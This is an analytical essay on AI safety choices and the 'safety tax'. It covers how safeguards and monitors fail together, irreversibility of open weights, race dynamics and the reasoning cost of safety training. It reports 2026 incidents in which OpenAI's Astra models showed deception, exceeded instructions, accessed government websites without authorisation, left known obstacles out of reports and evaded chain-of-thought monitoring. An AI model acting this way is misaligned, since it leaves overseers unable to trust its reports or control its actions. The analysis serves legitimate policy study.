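None of the evidence is strong. Strong evidence would require similar results from several independent groups working with frontier models in realistic conditions. The sizes of the risk reductions are also rough judgements, and someone who trusts the experiments less would rate several of the large ones as smaller.

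Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave concentration of power an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the evidence on which choices affect it is almost all argument. Closed weights concentrate power by leaving a few companies in charge of the technology. Limits on autonomy could disperse it, because employees who have to approve an agent's actions can refuse, just as a soldier can refuse an unlawful order. Monitoring helps if outsiders watch the developer, but could increase the risk if the developer or a government uses it to watch everyone else.

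### When safeguards fail together

The table treats the choices one at a time, but the effect of one often depends on another. Suppose access tiers let 20 percent of harmful attempts through and monitoring lets through 30 percent. If the two act independently, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

If the developer publishes the weights, both factors become 100 percent and every attempt gets through, because anyone can run a copy without an account or a monitor. But if an equally capable open model already exists, criminals can use it instead, so the 6 percent greatly understates how much misuse is possible.

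The calculation also shows why it is hard to say how much a single safeguard matters. Monitoring alone stops 70 percent of attempts, but adding it to access tiers reduces the share that gets through by only 14 percentage points, from 20 to 6 percent.

Real safeguards are seldom independent, because an attacker who is skilled enough to beat one is more likely to beat the other. In this example, amateurs make most of the attempts and professionals make the rest:

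| Attackers | Share of attempts | Get past access tiers | Get past monitoring | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Professionals | 20% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| All attackers | 100% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 20 percent of attempts still get past the access tiers and 30 percent get past the monitor, but 15 percent now get past both, two and a half times as many as before. Professionals make 96 percent of the attempts that succeed. In the extreme case, every attempt that gets past the access tiers also gets past the monitor, so 20 percent succeed and monitoring adds no protection.

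Dependence can also help the defender. The developer learns from an identity check what work a customer does, so a monitor may flag a company that registered to test hospital software but starts attacking a bank. If the monitor therefore misses only 10 percent of the attempts that get past the access tiers, the share that gets past both falls to 2 percent.

Attackers can also try again. An attacker with a 6 percent chance of success per attempt has a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models' safeguards. Closing an attacker's account after the first few failures could therefore matter more than a slightly better filter.

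Safeguards against loss of control can fail together too. If a model stops writing down its reasoning, every monitor that relies on that text gets worse at once. A second copy of the model that has to approve an agent's actions may share the agent's flaws. A developer gets more protection from safeguards that rely on different things, such as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and a network that physically can't reach the outside world.

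### Whether irreversible choices deserve priority

Publishing weights is the only one of the six choices that a developer can't undo, and some people think this is a reason to give it priority. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the underlying idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has value. They called this quasi-option value.

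Here is an example with invented figures. Publishing a model has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 50. Publishing it today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefits to 8, but tests during that year will show whether the model is harmful. The developer then publishes it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average.

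If the developer learns nothing from the tests and publishes the model anyway, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2. Waiting may also be a mistake if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, since the harm would happen regardless. The value of keeping the option open therefore depends on the developer learning something in time to act on it.

Several proposals apply this reasoning to open weights, some more strictly than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis before each release and calls it irresponsible to publish models that can create weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would hold back any model that its developer can't release safely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would suspend publication when a model crosses a red line in a dangerous field. If the danger is discovered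 only after publication, the framework has to rely on responses from the wider ecosystem.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats irreversibility as one cost among several. His model compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish now, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
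| Keep the model closed | 18.3% |
| Publish now, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the AI model closed was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range and 32.3 percent with a wider one. But the results do show that a penalty for irreversibility need not decide whether to keep a model closed. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A hostile state might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains important software has to wait. Closed access can also cause lasting damage, for example if a political group takes over the company that controls the model.

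The other five choices are easier to reverse on paper than in practice. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "retained option value" for the practical ability to change course after committing resources. A hospital can withdraw an agent's permissions in a minute, but if it has already dismissed the staff who did the work before, it may have to restore those permissions.

A reversible decision can have irreversible consequences. If a company turns off its monitors and an agent steals its model weights that night, turning the monitors back on the next day won't undo the theft. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) therefore considers how likely each action by an AI system is to contribute to an irreversible loss. By that standard, letting an unsupervised agent run a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses could be worse than publishing a weak model, even though the laboratory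 can remove the agent at any time.

Developers can't take back published weights, which is a good reason to demand more evidence before publishing them than before making a change that people can undo. Other choices may still affect risk more than openness does.

### The case that capability outweighs all six

People who put speed first can argue that how capable the systems are matters more than any of these choices. A language model from 2019 could not have caused a catastrophe even with published weights, complete autonomy and no monitoring, while a superintelligent system might cause one despite every precaution.

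The failure-mode analysis gives this argument some support, since none of the six choices mainly reduces a system's capability or strategic competence. More capable systems can also weaken the precautions, for instance by recognising tests or planning without writing anything down. If better models helped attackers enough to double both pass rates in the calculation above, from 20 to 40 percent and from 30 to 60 percent, the share of attempts that gets past both safeguards would quadruple, from 6 to 24 percent.

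Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap":

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, and slower development would give control more time to catch up. But the two have no common scale, so the equation only illustrates the idea. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, while a constant gap may already be dangerous.

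The forecasts about epidemics are evidence against the claim that capability outweighs everything else. The experts thought greater capability would raise the risk about fourfold and safeguards would cancel most of the increase. They may be wrong, but the same people estimated both effects. The later forecasting exercise also suggests that risk rises more slowly than capability. Participants thought that if AI made people five times as good at the laboratory tasks in the trial, a human-caused outbreak would become about twice as likely.

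Speed may not matter most even if capability does. Going slower delays a dangerous level of capability, but the world may still reach it, and how people build and use the systems will matter then. A delay reduces the risk only if people use the time well, partly by improving the six choices. They could also use it for alignment research, which might make the systems safer, or to negotiate an agreement never to build the most dangerous ones.

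The argument for putting speed first is strongest for loss of control to systems far more capable than their overseers. Monitoring and permissions work when people can judge what a system is doing and enforce limits on it, and at some level of capability they may no longer be able to. If no available combination of choices makes such a system acceptably safe, the remaining option is not to build it yet. The argument is much weaker for misuse of today's models, because slowing frontier development would not take published models away from criminals who can already use them. Going slower could reduce concentration of power by giving institutions more time to adapt, but it could also increase it if a few companies and governments had to enforce the slowdown, because they would gain more control over AI.

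## Whether safer choices slow capability progress

Whether the six choices are independent of speed depends on the size of the safety tax, which is what developers give up by taking the safer option. If every safer option delayed the next frontier model by years, the six choices would in effect be decisions about speed.

### Five forms of the tax

markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making a system safe destroys all its performance. Real precautions fall somewhere between, and the tax can take several forms:

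| Form of tax | Example | Effect on the next frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Filtering dangerous material out of the training text | Delays it, unless the developer buys more computers |
| Running cost | A classifier that checks every answer | None, unless it uses computers that research needs |
| Lost performance | A model that reasons less well after safety training | Delays it until further progress makes up the loss |
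| Delayed release | A finished model that waits for more tests | None, if research carries on in the meantime |
| Lost revenue | Customers whom the developer turns away | Delays it if there is less money for computers |

Monitoring can add to the cost of training a model as well as the cost of running it. During reinforcement learning, a model produces an enormous amount of text and takes many actions, and a careful developer monitors them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference (running a model) it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1 percent. OpenAI's system also begins with a detector that uses little compute, but it passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine an agent's whole sequence of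 actions.

### From extra compute to delay

Suppose a safer method needs (1 + *t*) times as much computing power to reach the same capability, where *t* is the tax. Developers' effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows *g*-fold each year. After *d* years it has grown by a factor of *g*ᵈ, so the developer has enough for the safer method when *g*ᵈ = 1 + *t*. The delay in years is therefore

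*d* = ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*g*)

Growth may now be faster than the illustrative fourfold a year, since METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving twice as fast as before. If effective compute now grows fourfold in six months instead of a year, *g* is 16 and every delay is half as long. This is a rough guess, because benchmark scores don't directly measure compute and the estimate covers only one company.

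| Compute needed | Example | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | Filtering training data, at most | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1.05 times | A 5 percent tax | 13 days | 6 days |
| 1.06 times | Storing dangerous knowledge in removable modules | 15 days | 8 days |
| 1.2 times | Monitoring, if it covered all the compute | 48 days | 24 days |
| 100 times | Weight-sparse transformers, at the low end | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

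A constant tax causes a constant delay. A developer with a 5 percent tax on every model stays 13 days behind where it would otherwise have been. A tax that slows the growth of compute is worse in the long run because the delay keeps growing. If lost revenue reduced *g* from 4 to 3.8, five years' worth of progress would take about 70 days longer.

The formula leaves out delays that more compute can't shorten. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had to examine research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of the workloads involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which delayed them by about two weeks regardless of how fast compute was growing.

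The formula also assumes that the developer can't buy extra computers or take them from other work, and it ignores the delays that a precaution prevents. It gives the delay for one developer, not for the frontier. If the leader's closest rival is 20 days behind, the leader's precaution delays the frontier by at most 20 days.

### How the tax changes with capability

The formula treats *t* as fixed, but the tax may change as systems become more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, considers how much investment in safety a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a solution that needs very little further investment once found, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others keep coming back, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting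 codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still slightly reduce efficiency with each use.

Cotton-Barratt measures both kinds of investment in the same units, such as dollars. A developer that has spent $100 million on capabilities and $10 million on safety has paid a tax of 10 percent. This measure is broader than *t* because it includes the research needed to learn how to make a system safe.

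The required safety tax starts low, because a weak technology can't do much harm. It eventually settles at a constant level, when nothing important is left to discover. Cotton-Barratt expects it to peak in between, while developers are still putting resources into finding solutions as well as applying them. For example, a technology might need a tax of 1 percent at first, 50 percent at the peak and 5 percent in the long run.

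He guesses that the height of this peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the final level is. Paying would be relatively easy if the tax never exceeded 0.1 percent, but it would take very serious coordination if safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capabilities.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the extra resources needed to make AI safe will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, the fact that many precautions require few resources today is weak evidence about what they will require when they matter most. Monitoring already seems to be a recurring problem, because each generation of models has been harder to monitor through its written reasoning. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, he adds that AI systems that automate research could change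 the conditions in which more powerful systems emerge, so speeding up beneficial uses of AI first might help a lot. For instance, AI that was good at safety research could lower the peak before developers reached it.

The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. It is smaller for someone who tolerates a 10 percent chance of disaster than for someone who tolerates 1 percent. That difference may be small for a well-understood technology, but it could be very large for AI because nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

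### Whether safety training damages reasoning

Researchers have measured lost performance more directly than most other forms of the tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The models had 32 billion weights each and were all based on the same ordinary language model. Each went through 1,000 training examples five times. In one version, every example had the same short thought followed by a refusal, while in the other, the examples contained long chains of reasoning.

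The researchers then tested the models on difficult mathematics and science questions, and asked them 1,000 harmful questions that they had not seen before. These are the results for one model, s1.1-32B:

| Stage | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short thoughts | 32.5% | 0.8% |
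| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with short thoughts almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of its drawback was the lost performance.

The loss of accuracy also varied between models. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training with long reasoning reduced accuracy on the science questions by only one percentage point, perhaps because a closely related model had written the examples. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. For the third model, the same training reduced accuracy by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly.

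Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and be safe afterwards. But their safety training was simple, with five passes over the same thousand refusals and no reasoning problems mixed in. It may do more damage than the methods a frontier company would use.

Later work has tried to reduce the damage. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax using the change in a model's reasoning performance, *J*:

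Δ = *J*(after safety training) − *J*(before safety training)

There is a tax only if Δ is negative. For s1.1-32B, training with long reasoning gave a Δ of 56.3 − 63.4 = −7.1 points. The *SAVeR²* method is designed to keep Δ at zero or above. It first teaches a model to consider safety while reasoning, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model with several rewards that a program can verify.

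*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts to reduce the loss. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Another study got a better trade-off from examples with shorter reasoning, even though the fixed short thoughts in Huang's experiment did the most harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such methods reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it. However, the survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out by definition any model that escapes it.

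Good reasoning and safety can go together in a finished model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by Huawei researchers, compared 32 models, and the three that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models. This doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because the study compared different developers' models, not the same model before and after safety training. The three safest models might have reasoned even better without that training.

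### When safety scores measure capability

Sometimes a safety score improves only because the model has become more capable, so the improvement seems to involve no trade-off. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often this happened with the models of the time.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

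| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
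| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table measured capability at least as well as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting this kind of progress as progress on safety.

Much can depend on whether a benchmark like GPQA is labeled a measure of safety or of capability. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Huang and colleagues used it to measure how much reasoning ability models lost through safety training.

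These correlations help show when safety requires extra work. A developer gets a better ETHICS score by building a more capable model, which requires no extra work but isn't a safer choice either. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a developer had to do extra work just to keep it at the same level. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, and a correlation can't prove that capability caused the change. Still, capability seems to help models recognise the right thing to do much more than it helps them do it.

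### Why a small tax may go unpaid

Even a delay of a few days can be too much for a company in a close race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman explained why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Here is a version for two companies, with the delay from safety work measured in days.

Two companies are racing, and the first to finish wins. If neither took any precautions, the leader would finish *L* days ahead. Taking every precaution would delay a company by *D* days. A company that takes a share *s* of the precautions is delayed by *sD* days, and its system is safe with probability *s*. Each company values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 1, a company thinks its rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

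Suppose the leader takes a share *s* of the precautions. The follower can overtake it by taking slightly less than *s* − *L*/*D*. It gains by doing this if

*s* − *L*/*D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *L*/(*eD*).

The leader can take at most a share *L*/(*eD*) of the precautions without giving its rival a reason to gamble, where *L* is the lead, *D* is the time full safety takes and *e* is the enmity. If full safety takes 13 days, the lead is 5 days and the enmity is 1, that share is 5/13 and the risk of disaster is 62 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 23 percent. With a lead of 13 days or more, the leader can take every precaution at any level of enmity.

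The tax therefore matters only in relation to the lead. Companies can accept a three-month tax when the leader is a year ahead, but may not accept a one-week tax when the leader is a day ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra competitors and better information about rivals can each increase the danger, the latter because a company that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a related model in which companies divide their spending between safety and performance.

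These races are much harsher than the real market. A company that releases a model 13 days late still has customers, and OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a leading company will sometimes accept such a delay. A winner-takes-all race would be more realistic if the first company to automate AI research could stay ahead permanently.

Competition affects companies' safety policies. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. There is also a safety argument for such adjustments. A safety framework quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

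### What can reward the safer choice

According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to get developers to accept the tax and reducing it. In the race model, halving the tax has the same effect as doubling the leader's lead.

Amodei thinks that market forces can lead companies to adopt responsible practices even when those practices put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and a rival's interest in a practice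 doesn't prove that it adopted it. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They may notice a published safety report or a model that deletes their files, but not whether a developer monitors its internal agents properly. Embedded evaluators could make such practices visible.

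Legal liability would give companies a financial reason to take precautions that customers never notice. Suppose a precaution costs a company $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. This reduces the expected damage by $100 million, so a company that would have to pay for the accident should take the precaution. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the disaster may destroy the courts that would enforce payment.

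Regulation can hold every competitor to the same safety requirements, so that none loses ground by meeting them. California and the European Union already have rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI has published an explanation of how its safety practices meet them. It says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A law requiring this would protect careful companies by stopping careless ones from overtaking them, but for the same reason it could slow the frontier as a whole.

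### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI publicly gave up a planned release over safety concerns. It had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

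The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to keep going when it should stop and ask. The model may therefore have become less safe as it became more capable, much as sycophancy grew with capability in Ren's older models.

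OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th of that month. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improvement on GPT-6. The effect on research is harder to judge, because developers can learn from a model without releasing it and outsiders don't know whether GPT-6.2 arrived later than OpenAI had planned.

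A separate pause probably affected research more. In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said that training would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training. OpenAI had also begun to require Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use it, which can delay research as well as sales.

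The delay did not produce a clearly safer model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's standard seems to have prevented the release of a worse-aligned model without making GPT-6.2 better aligned than GPT-6.

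Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so it could also have lowered the standard if a rival had been about to overtake it.

### What the six choices cost

The cost of each choice depends on how strict a version a developer adopts:

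| Choice | Cost to the pace of development | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Little | Keeping weights private requires no extra compute, and filtering data for an open release adds less than 1 percent |
| Access tiers | Little | Good classifiers add about 1 percent to running costs, though a developer may lose some customers |
| Agent autonomy | Little for approval of risky actions, much for refusing to build agents | A few approvals add minutes to a task, but agents can learn in ways that tools can't |
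| Deployment surface | Little in most places, much in AI research | Keeping AI out of hospitals doesn't delay its successor, but keeping it out of research does |
| Architecture | Unknown | A generous limit on depth costs nothing today, but latent reasoning might eventually work much better than text |
| Monitoring | Moderate now, unknown later | It adds about 20 percent to the inference it covers, and future models may be harder to monitor |

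Suppose a developer filters its training data, which adds 1 percent to the compute it needs, and monitors everything its models do, which adds 20 percent. Together these precautions multiply the compute needed by 1.01 × 1.20 = 1.212, which causes a delay of 51 days if *g* is 4. This estimate is probably too high, because not all of a developer's compute goes to inference that needs monitoring. Keeping weights private, vetting some customers and asking a person to approve risky actions would add little to the delay.

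World A also keeps its models away from the computers that train their successors, which could slow progress far more than all its other measures combined. If removing its agents left OpenAI with a quarter of its research labour, Tadepalli's equation implies that research would continue at 0.25^0.55, or about 47 percent, of its former speed. Progress that previously took a year would then take almost 26 months.
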